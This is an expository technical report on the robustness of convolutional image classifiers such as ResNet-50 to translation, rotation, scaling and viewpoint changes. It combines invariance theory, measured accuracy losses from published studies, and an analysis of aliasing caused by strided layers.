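# Robustness of convolutional networks to geometric distribution shift

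## Geometric transformations and the parts of a residual network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image by applying the same small learned filters at every position. As a classifier, it assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. Its robustness to geometric distribution shift is how reliably its labels stay correct when objects appear at different positions, orientations, sizes or viewing angles than in the training images. Much of the research concerns residual networks (ResNets), a family of very deep convolutional networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is a common test case.

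In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested an unmodified ResNet-50 on a photograph of a revolver. The network labelled it "revolver", but after they rotated and shifted the photograph, it answered "mousetrap". It had been trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The revolver is a worst case, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for a harmful combination among rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 24 pixels on a 299-pixel image. Transformations chosen without such a search also reduce accuracy. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50 that labelled 80.34% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and 67.65% of rotated ones.

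### Transformations as maps of pixel coordinates

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a geometric transformation moves those numbers to new places. Take the centre of the image as the origin and let (u, v) be the horizontal and vertical position of a pixel. An affine transformation sends that pixel to

u′ = a·u + b·v + p
v′ = c·u + d·v + q

with the same six constants for the whole image. Points on a line stay on a line under such a map, and the ratios of distances along the line do not change, as Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, note. The familiar transformations are special cases:

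| Transformation | u′ | v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by (p, q) | u + p | v + q |
| Rotation by angle θ | u·cos θ − v·sin θ | u·sin θ + v·cos θ |
| Scaling by factor s | s·u | s·v |
| Shear by factor k | u + k·v | v |

With the centre of the image as the origin, a 30-degree rotation moves the pixel at (100, 0) to (86.6, 50), which lies between grid points. Software therefore has to interpolate, blending the values of neighbouring pixels, which slightly blurs the image. A translation by a whole number of pixels needs no blending. Most transformations also leave part of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty part with black, while Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of the image into a mosaic, transformed the mosaic and cut out the middle.

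To compute the new image, a program uses the inverse map to find where each new pixel's content came from. If the content moves three columns to the right, column 10 of the new image takes its value from column 7 of the old one. This is why the textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) has an inverse in its formula for a transformed image, x(g⁻¹u), where g is the transformation and u is the position. The minus signs in the proof below appear for the same reason.

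A change of 3D viewpoint moves the object or the camera before the camera forms the image. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) simulated this by rotating a 3D model, such as a school bus, about three axes, moving it in three dimensions and rendering a new picture. Rotating the bus hides some of its surfaces and exposes others, so no affine map connects the old picture to the new one. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of the poses that another network, Inception-v3, had misclassified. The sampled poses covered every orientation and a wide range of distances, so many were views that ImageNet photographs seldom contain.

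### Distribution shift and the unchanged label

Machine learning ordinarily assumes that training and test images come from the same probability distribution, meaning that they show the same kinds of object, in the same proportions, photographed in the same ways. A distribution shift is any departure from that assumption. In a geometric shift, the position, orientation, size or viewpoint changes while the correct labels stay the same. For example, a network might be trained on upright cars and tested on overturned ones.

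Small translations are a borderline case of distribution shift. He et al. trained on random 224-pixel crops of larger images, so the training data already contained objects at many positions, and an image shifted by one pixel is almost as typical as the original. The predicted label can still change. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved a crop diagonally by one pixel and found that ResNet-50's top label changed for 6% of images with one software package's trained network and 14% with another's. Unfamiliar positions are a poor explanation for these changes, which makes the network's design a plausible cause.

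A cat moved to the left of the frame is still a cat. *Geometric Deep Learning* uses the term "symmetry" for a transformation that leaves the category unchanged. Which transformations qualify depends on the labels. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) therefore lists large rotations as unsafe for images of digits, though rotations of 1 to 30 degrees can help in most classification tasks. The training recipe in *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) omits horizontal translation for digit images because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. Mirroring may change the meaning of a road sign but not the label of a tissue sample, which can lie either way up under the microscope. Experimenters limit the allowed angles and distances partly because a changed prediction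 counts as an error only if the correct label has stayed the same.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an image, T a transformation, and f a network or some part of one. Then f is invariant to T if, for every x,

f(T(x)) = f(x),

and equivariant to T if

f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).

Equivariance means that f and T commute, so transforming the image and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming its output. A classifier should be invariant to translation, but a network that marks the outline of an object pixel by pixel should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the object.

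If the input and output are on different grids, a matching transformation T′ replaces T on the right-hand side. When a layer halves the width of its input, an input translation of two pixels should appear as an output translation of one, but an input translation of one pixel has no whole-pixel counterpart. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses the terms periodic-N equivariance and periodic-N invariance for properties that hold only when the translation distance is a multiple of N. Signal-processing books routinely use "shift-invariant" for what this report calls equivariant, as *Geometric Deep Learning* points out.

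A classifier can be invariant without being accurate. For example, one that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly invariant but almost always wrong. Invariance also comes in degrees, because the scores inside a network can change considerably before the top label does. Shifman and Weiss (2024) therefore measured the stability of the label and of the internal representation separately in *Lost in Translation*.

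### From image to label in a ResNet-50

ResNet-50 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. Its basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights; the layer places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and stores the sum at the corresponding place in an output grid, the feature map. It then repeats this at the next position with the same weights. For a single channel,

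y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over the cells (a, b) of the filter. With several input channels the layer sums over those as well, and each filter produces one output channel.

The first convolution has 64 filters of 7 by 7 weights and a stride of 2. Stride is the step between the positions at which a layer computes outputs, so a stride of 2 skips every other position and halves the feature map's width and height to 112. Near the edges of the image, the filter extends past the border, so padding adds a frame of extra values, usually zeros, around the image. Next, batch normalisation rescales each channel, and then ReLU replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

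The next layer is max pooling, which summarises each small window of a feature map by its largest value. ResNet-50 uses 3 by 3 windows with a stride of 2, which reduces the map to 56 positions per side. Zhang splits the operation into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, which discards most of the results. The split is useful because the two steps behave very differently under translation.

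Sixteen residual blocks make up the rest of the convolutional part. Each computes

y = F(x) + x,

where F is a stack of three convolutions with filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 1 by 1. The path that carries x around F is the skip connection, and a last ReLU acts on the sum. He and colleagues devised the block because plain networks had become harder to train as they grew: a plain network of 34 layers had a higher training error than one of 18. With a skip connection, a block that has nothing useful to add can push F towards zero and pass its input along.

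Three of the sixteen blocks are strided. In these blocks, F(x) is half as wide as x, so the skip connection has to shrink x before the two can be added. It does this using a convolution with 1 by 1 filters and a stride of 2, which also adjusts the number of channels.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Contents | Side of feature map | Channels | Input pixels per grid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 by 7 filters, stride 2 | 112 | 64 | 2 |
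| Max pooling | 3 by 3 windows, stride 2 | 56 | 64 | 4 |
| Stage 1 | 3 residual blocks | 56 | 256 | 4 |
| Stage 2 | 4 residual blocks, the first strided | 28 | 512 | 8 |
| Stage 3 | 6 residual blocks, the first strided | 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Stage 4 | 3 residual blocks, the first strided | 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

The network halves the resolution five times, so each side of the final feature map is 1/32 as long as the input's. An object that moves by one pixel in the photograph moves by 1/32 of a step on this 7 by 7 grid. Global average pooling then replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers and no grid. The linear classifier computes 1,000 weighted sums of those numbers, one per class, and softmax converts the sums into probabilities.

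### An ideal network under translation

If every stride is 1 and the image wraps around, so that pixels shifted off the right edge re-enter on the left, the network is exactly invariant to whole-pixel translation. One row of N pixels, with positions counted modulo N, is enough to prove this. Translation by s pixels is (Tx)(i) = x(i − s).

- **Convolution.** The output for x is y(i) = Σ w(a)·x(i + a). For the translated row it is Σ w(a)·x(i + a − s), which equals y(i − s). The output has moved by s.
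- **ReLU.** It acts on each position separately, so max(0, x(i − s)) is the old output moved by s. Batch normalisation at test time also treats all positions of a channel alike, and max pooling with a stride of 1 applies one rule everywhere.
- **Skip connection.** If F commutes with T, then F(Tx) + Tx = T(F(x) + x).
- **Global average pooling.** The mean of y(i − s) over all i equals the mean of y(i), because the same N numbers appear in a different order.

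If every operation in a chain commutes with T, so does the whole chain. The linear classifier therefore receives the same values before and after the translation and returns the same scores.

Azulay and Weiss give a compact version of this argument and stress that the guarantee holds for any weights and any image, even one unlike anything in the training set. They contrast this full invariance with partial invariance, which a system can learn from translated training examples and which covers only patterns similar to those examples. Zhang checked the equivariance step on VGG, an older convolutional network, using wrap-around images of 32 by 32 pixels. Every feature map before the first subsampling moved exactly with the image.

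Convolution is also the only linear operation that commutes with every wrap-around translation. An appendix of *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) contains a proof. An unrestricted linear layer on N pixels has N² weights. Equivariance forces each row of the weight matrix to be a copy of the row above shifted by one place, which leaves only N free weights, those of a single filter.

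The ideal network is the standard for judging each component of a real one. A component can cause a translation failure only if it makes its line of the proof false. ResNet-50 departs from the ideal in its five stride-2 steps and in its zero padding, which makes positions near the border different from the rest.

Real photographs also depart from the ideal case because they do not wrap around at the edges. When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters on the other side, so the network's final average includes different values. Shifman and Weiss measured the effect on AFC, a network designed to guarantee invariance to wrap-around translation. They cropped each test image from a larger one and chose the most damaging one-pixel shift of the crop. AFC's label changed for just under 3% of images, compared with nearly 14% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The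 two networks also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that AFC keeps most of its benefit on realistic images, though not its guarantee.

The argument does not cover rotation or scaling. The convolution step works for translation because the filter applies the same weights to the same values at the patch's new position. Rotating the image by 90 degrees turns a vertical edge into a horizontal one, so a filter tuned to vertical edges responds weakly at every position and its channel average falls. Scaling has a similar effect because an edge twice as wide fits a 3 by 3 filter differently. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested rotation as a control in their work on VGG-16, where adding global average pooling had roughly halved the accuracy lost to translation in their best variant. As the rotation angle increased from 0 to 20 degrees, the accuracy of every variant declined steadily,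 with or without the extra pooling.

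## How much accuracy is lost under translation, rotation and scaling

A standard ImageNet ResNet loses less than two percentage points of accuracy when every test image is shifted by a tenth of its width, rotated by 10 degrees or resized by a fifth. It loses about a third of its accuracy when the images are rotated by 90 degrees, and more than half when a search picks the most damaging small rotation and translation for each image. A figure for lost accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how severe the transformation was and how it was chosen.

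### Average-case accuracy, worst-case accuracy and consistency

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the test images, yᵢ the correct label of xᵢ, and f(x) the label that the network gives to x. Let 𝒯 be the set of allowed transformations, for example all translations of up to three pixels. The bracket [ … ] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

average-case accuracy = mean over i and over T in 𝒯 of [f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

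worst-case accuracy = mean over i of the minimum over T in 𝒯 of [f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

consistency = mean over i and over pairs S, T in 𝒯 of [f(S(xᵢ)) = f(T(xᵢ))]

An image counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under every allowed transformation. Consistency ignores the correct label altogether.

Suppose there are ten test images and ten allowed translations, so each network makes 100 predictions. Network A mislabels each image under exactly one translation, a different one for each image. Network B mislabels one image under all ten translations, always with the same wrong label, and makes no other mistakes.

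| | Average-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Network B | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Both networks make ten mistakes in 100 predictions, but network A misclassifies each image under exactly one of its ten translations. Those translations form 45 pairs, nine of which include the misclassified one, so A's labels agree in the other 36 pairs, or 80%.

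Average-case accuracy suits a camera that photographs each object once, at a position nobody controls. Worst-case accuracy matters more if someone can choose the position, or if a single mistake in a long video causes harm.

Shifman and Weiss compute consistency by pairing each original image with a shifted copy. They also report a worst-case measure, the share of images whose label stays the same under every allowed shift. With a shift size of nine pixels, ResNet-50 had a consistency of 91.6%, but only 69.8% of images kept the same label under every shift.

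### Losses on ImageNet by severity

Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, tested PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, applying one transformation at a time. Accuracy losses in the table are in percentage points.

| Transformation | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Loss | ResNet-152 accuracy (%) | Loss |
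|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | – | 78.3 | – |
| Rotation by 5° | 75.5 | 0.6 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 10° | 74.5 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 1.2 |
| Rotation by 25° | 69.4 | 6.7 | 73.2 | 5.1 |
| Rotation by 45° | 60.9 | 15.3 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| Rotation by 90° | 49.7 | 26.4 | 53.4 | 24.9 |
| Translation right by 2% of width | 75.9 | 0.2 | 78.2 | 0.1 |
| Translation right by 10% | 75.4 | 0.7 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
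| Translation right by 25% | 71.2 | 5.0 | 74.0 | 4.3 |
| Translation right by 35% | 64.5 | 11.6 | 67.8 | 10.5 |
| Translation right by 50% | 46.8 | 29.3 | 50.2 | 28.1 |
| Enlargement to 1.2 times | 74.6 | 1.5 | 77.0 | 1.3 |
| Enlargement to 1.5 times | 71.3 | 4.8 | 74.1 | 4.3 |
| Enlargement to 1.75 times | 68.1 | 8.0 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| Reduction to 0.8 times | 74.2 | 1.9 | 76.9 | 1.4 |
| Reduction to 0.5 times | 59.5 | 16.6 | 64.5 | 13.9 |
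| Reduction to 0.3 times | 25.1 | 51.1 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Reduction to 0.2 times | 4.7 | 71.4 | 7.5 | 70.8 |
| Upside-down flip | 51.6 | 24.6 | 54.1 | 24.2 |

Accuracy is nearly flat for small changes and then falls more and more steeply. Moving the images up by a tenth of their height lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points, and moving them up by half lowered it by 28.1. Mirroring them left to right lowered it by only 0.2. The direction of a translation makes little difference.

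Shrinking an image reduces accuracy far more than enlarging it. Both networks lose more than 90% of their accuracy when 224-pixel images are shrunk to a fifth of their original width, or about 45 pixels. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured a similar bell-shaped accuracy curve for VGG-16 at scaling factors from 0.1 to 2.0. All their variants followed it, including those they had made more robust to translation.

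The extra depth of ResNet-152 helps a little. It loses less than ResNet-50 in every row, but by at most about four points. Rotation also reduces the accuracy of networks that aren't convolutional. Maheshwari tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another instead of sliding filters across the image. Its accuracy started at 76.6% and fell by 16.7 points at 45 degrees and 30.0 at 90 degrees, slightly more than ResNet-50's.

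These averages hide large differences between classes. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, rotated images class by class and recorded the probability that a ResNet and the older AlexNet assigned to each label. Rotation had no effect on oranges, which look the same at every angle. For objects with an axis of symmetry, the probability of the correct label fell and then recovered as the rotation reached 180 degrees.

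### The most damaging small transformation

Engstrom and colleagues compared random transformations with the worst ones from the same range. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. As in the revolver test, they rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their size, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. To find the worst case for each image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions.

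| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, small ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random translation | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst translation | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Random rotation | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst rotation | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Random rotation and translation | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst rotation and translation | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid includes the unchanged image, so an image that the network already mislabels counts as a failure in the bottom row. The search found transformations that made ResNet-50 mislabel about 59% of the ImageNet images it had originally labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, the share was 97%.

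Rotation lowers accuracy more than translation does, and the two together lower it more than either alone. The figures date from 2017 to 2019 and are for networks with ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 56% by changing the training and taking a vote over the network's predictions for several transformed copies of each image.

Measured worst-case accuracy also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. ResNet-50 scored 47.8% on the worst of ten random combinations per image. Engstrom and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the angle and position in the direction that increases the network's error. This lowered accuracy only to 63.1%, about the same as a single random transformation. The error has many small local peaks as the angle and position vary, and the ascent gets stuck on them. A network may fail at one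 angle and classify the same image correctly at a larger one. Even the 775-point grid can miss a harmful combination between its points, so 31.4% is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy for the range.

The result for ten random combinations also indicates that some images are robust to nearly every transformation in the range while others are fragile. If each transformation had an independent 63.4% chance of a correct label, only about 1% of images would be classified correctly under all ten, but 47.8% were. Most of the images for which the search found an error were misclassified on only a small part of the grid, but a substantial minority were misclassified on a fifth of it or more.

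The two ImageNet studies differ somewhat on how much accuracy is lost under rotation. Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 8.1 points under random rotations of up to 30 degrees, which average 15 degrees. Maheshwari's lost only 1.6 points at 10 degrees and 6.7 at 25. Both networks labelled about 76% of unchanged images correctly, but they came from different software packages, and the studies used different programs to transform the images. Two published losses can therefore differ by several points even when the architecture is the same.

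### What can inflate a measured loss

Transforming an image usually changes more than its geometry. It can push part of the object out of the frame, leave black corners, blur the picture through interpolation, or destroy fine detail through resizing. Each of these can lower accuracy even when the new position or angle alone would not.

Cropping and empty corners become serious at intermediate angles. Rotating a square image by 45 degrees about its centre pushes about 17% of its content out of the frame and leaves an equally large area to fill. A 90-degree rotation and an upside-down flip both preserve every pixel value, with no interpolation or empty corners. Yet the 90-degree rotation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.4 points and the flip lowered it by 24.6, both more than the 45-degree rotation did, so unfamiliar orientation alone is enough to cause a large loss.

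Interpolation blur probably contributes little to the accuracy loss under rotation. A 5-degree rotation already places most pixels between grid points, much as a 45-degree rotation does, yet it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points from all causes combined.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of cropping by surrounding each image with a black margin wide enough to keep all its content in view, then training new networks on the padded images. On CIFAR-10, padding raised accuracy under the worst translation from 66.2% to 83.4%, which removed about two-thirds of the loss, but it lowered accuracy under the worst rotation from 24.7% to 12.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and translation was 15.4%, half the figure without padding. Loss of content can explain much of the damage from translation in small images, but it does not explain the damage from rotation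 or the ImageNet results.

Accuracy also depends on what fills the gaps that a transformation leaves in the image. When Engstrom and colleagues filled them with a mirror image of the picture instead of black, networks trained with one filling lost considerable accuracy on the other. A network trained with both did about as well as the better of the two networks trained with only one. Part of a measured loss can therefore come from borders that differ from those in the training images.

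Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, criticises earlier translation tests on similar grounds. In some experiments, both Azulay and Weiss and Zhang padded and resized the test images but used networks trained on ordinary photographs, so the test images differed from the training images in size and surroundings as well as position. Shrinking the image to make room for movement, as Azulay and Weiss did, also removes detail. Moving a crop within a larger photograph avoids the padding, but the crop can move only a short distance before the object starts to leave the frame.

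Gunasekar's own design removes these confounding factors. For training, each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image was placed in the centre of a 48-by-48-pixel canvas of the dataset's mean colour. For testing, Gunasekar moved the image to each of the 17 by 17 possible positions, up to eight pixels from the centre in each direction. The whole image stayed visible at the same size, and plain borders were also present in training. The canvas was then enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels in both training and testing.

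A ResNet-18 trained without data augmentation labelled 90.85% of the images correctly at the centre and 81.82% at the worst of the 289 positions. Near the centre, a total displacement of two pixels could lower accuracy by more than 5%. The result is a median over three training runs. Only the position changes, so translation must cause the nine-point loss. Mild random cropping in training removes most of this loss.

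The figure of 81.82% is the lowest of 289 accuracies, each of which Gunasekar measured with all the images moved to the same position. Worst-case accuracy, as defined above, uses the most damaging position for each image separately, so it can be much lower. Network A in the ten-image example scores 90% at every position but has a worst-case accuracy of zero.

Convolution helped in this experiment. Without augmentation, the accuracy of the non-convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, fell by 30% to 50% at their worst positions. Gunasekar used small images and trained from scratch, so the gap may be a different size on ImageNet.

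### Changes of viewpoint

Changes in viewpoint produce the largest accuracy losses in this literature. Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles and street furniture, against a plain background. In common views, with the object upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees, Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs is lower, at 77.45%, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle. With random orientations and positions, the median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%.

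The drop from 83% to 3% combines the effects of several changes. Alcorn and colleagues required only the object's centre to lie within the frame, so part of the object could be cut off. Correct answers were concentrated among close views, so small apparent size accounts for some of the failures. Orientation accounts for others, because the network did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look alike from every side. Accuracy typically differed by only about two points between bright, medium and dark scenes. Alcorn and colleagues consider labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task, since some views do not contain enough information.

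Their sensitivity test is less open to that objection. It starts from poses that the network labels correctly and changes one parameter at a time. For each starting pose, they tried 100 random new values and noted the smallest change that caused an error.

| Parameter changed | Typical smallest damaging change | Share of random new values that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 2.0 pixels | 42% |
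| Vertical position | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Distance from the camera | 5.4% of the object's area in the image | 81% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 10.31° | 69% |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 8.02° | 83% |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 9.17° | 81% |

The values are medians over objects and random starting poses, not typical photographs, and many of these poses were already close to a failure. This probably explains why 9 degrees of roll could be harmful here, while rotating ordinary ImageNet images by 10 degrees reduced accuracy only slightly on average.

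*Objaverse* (2022) describes a similar test on CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with captions. The test shows each 3D object in 12 random orientations. Accuracy on a random view was far lower than the share of objects recognised in at least one view, partly because a model has 12 chances to succeed on the second measure and only one on the first.

Real photographs give a better idea than rendered images of how networks perform in practice. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their homes. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The researchers kept 50,000 of nearly 96,000 photographs, covering 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

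On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks from 2012 to 2018, including ResNet-152, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. VentureBeat's *MIT and IBM’s ObjectNet shows that AI struggles at object detection* reports a fall from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. Scores that high presumably count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's first five guesses.

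The drop also reflects changes other than geometric shift. Barbu and colleagues varied the background along with rotation and viewpoint, and the objects differ from those in ImageNet. Workers could match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are hard to balance in unusual poses.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, also pointed out that many of the photographs show several objects, so a classifier that must choose one label may name the wrong one. Borji drew boxes around the intended objects in the 18,574 photographs of shared classes and ran six networks, including ResNet-152, on the boxes alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

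Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, so the improvement over the published results was only 10 to 15 points. Even if the full 30 points were added to those results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. The boxes also make the object larger in the network's input, so the improvement comes partly from scale and partly from removing clutter.

### Where newer models stand

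The ObjectNet gap has largely closed for the biggest recent models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces a family of vision transformers trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. The largest scored 88.2% on the shared ObjectNet classes and 85.4% on ImageNet. This comparison slightly overstates the model's robustness, because the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes and the ObjectNet score covers 113. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, it scored 79.0%. The smallest model still had a gap, scoring 71.9% on the shared classes and 78.4% on ImageNet.

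*DINOv3* (2025) presents a model that learns from images without captions or labels. The model scored 88.4% on ImageNet and 79.0% on ObjectNet, where its predecessor DINOv2 scored 13 points lower. Both models differ from a 2015 ResNet in size, architecture and training data, so their scores do not show which change narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy.

Small translations have become less harmful too, though they still change some predicted labels. On Shifman and Weiss's nine-pixel test, the share of predicted labels that stayed the same under every shift rose from 69.8% for ResNet-50 to 85.7% for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network. DINOv2 reached 84.2%.

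For reduced image size, tolerance appears to rise with general accuracy. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank the input of 20 ImageNet classifiers, among them ResNets from 18 to 152 layers, ConvNeXts and vision transformers. For each one he found the characteristic scale S, the smallest relative size at which the network keeps a fixed share of its full-size accuracy. The best-fitting line was

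S = 1.639 − 1.282·A,

where A is the accuracy at full size. A network with 76% accuracy would need images at about 0.66 of full size, and one with 84% about 0.56. The correlation between S and A was −0.89. Once accuracy was in the equation, the number of parameters added almost nothing. The type of architecture had no statistically significant effect either, but 20 networks from seven families are too few to rule one out.

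Unusual poses remained difficult for most models in 2024. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) tested people, image classifiers such as ConvNeXt and ViT, and general-purpose models that accept images. People did very well and Gemini 1.5 was highly robust, but the classifiers, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were unreliable. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the classifiers, which suggests that people need extra processing time to recognize objects in unusual poses. Far stronger models have since replaced the three general-purpose models named here.

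*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) reports viewpoint instability in nine widely used vision models, including CLIP, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. It distinguishes uncommon views, such as a cushion seen from an odd side, from accidental ones, such as an angle that hides the picture on a painting. More training data could help with uncommon views, but accidental views may lack the information needed to label the object.

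Rotation in the image plane is still a weakness in 2026, although the newest results concern tasks other than classification. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2 on segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, and scores the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. Wrap-around translation lowered the score only from 0.762 to 0.760, but a 90-degree rotation lowered it to 0.456.

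*Which Way Is Up?* (November 2026) tests five models that reconstruct a 3D scene and the camera positions from a set of photographs. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered the accuracy of the estimated camera positions in every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by 0.03 for VGGT-Ω, the most robust model, and by 0.36 for Depth Anything 3. Photographs that people had actually taken sideways caused losses of 0.04 to 0.29.

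## Strides and pooling

The proof of translation invariance does not apply to ResNet-50 because the network has five stride-2 steps. Each step keeps only every second value, so if its input shifts by one position, it keeps the values it would otherwise have discarded. These usually differ from the values it kept before, so later layers receive a different input even though the image has hardly changed.

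### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Keeping every second pixel leaves a row that is all light or all dark, depending on where the sampling starts. This effect, called aliasing, turns fine detail into false coarse detail because the samples are too far apart. Zhang compares it to film, where a wheel can seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second.

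Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if there are more than two of them in each cycle of its finest pattern. A feature map sampled with a stride of 2 therefore meets this condition only if every pattern in it repeats over more than four positions. Anti-aliasing removes finer patterns by smoothing the map before sampling. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the condition for a stride of d in both directions as almost no content at frequencies above π/d radians per position.

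The damage to a ResNet's final average is easy to calculate. Let E be the sum of the values at even positions in a row and O the sum at odd positions. Write S = E + O for the total and A = E − O for the difference. Then

E = (S + A)/2 and O = (S − A)/2.

A stride of 2 gives values that add up to E before a one-pixel translation and to O after it. The sums agree only if A = 0, which means that the row contains none of the light-dark alternation. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, derive the same relation for every frequency ω:

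Y(ω) = [X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π)]/2,

where X is the spectrum before sampling and Y the spectrum after it. The second term is the alias. Its sign flips when the image moves by one pixel.

### A worked example

Zhang illustrates the problem with a row of eight values that wraps around at the ends. Max pooling here has a width of 2, so each output is the larger of two neighbours.

| Step | Original row | Row moved one place to the right |
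|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Max pooling with stride 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum at stride 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Blur with (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Every second value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

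With ordinary max pooling, shifting the input one place to the right can double the average output. Taking the maximum doesn't cause this change, because the stride-1 results only move one place to the right with the input. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) proves that any pooling rule that treats all positions alike is equivariant to translation at stride 1, and that only the subsampling breaks the symmetry.

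The blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Applied to the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1, it gives (−1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0 everywhere. The blur therefore makes A exactly zero for any input, so the two averages are always equal after one such step. The outputs still differ, and a later layer can use that difference to produce different averages.

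### Exact equivariance for 1 translation in 1,024

Subsampling a row x by a factor of two gives y(i) = x(2i). If the row moves by s places, the output becomes x(2i − s). For an even distance s = 2t, this equals y(i − t), so the output moves by t places. For an odd distance, the output consists of the odd-indexed values of x, which the original output did not contain.

A second stride-2 layer imposes the same condition on t, so s must be a multiple of 4. After five such layers, s must be a multiple of 2⁵ = 32. The same holds for vertical shifts, so only 1 in 32² = 1,024 two-dimensional whole-pixel translations qualifies. For a 224×224 image with wrap-around, that is 49 of the 50,176 possible translations. Azulay and Weiss do the same calculation for InceptionResNetV2, using their figure of 60 for its total stride, and get 1 in 3,600.

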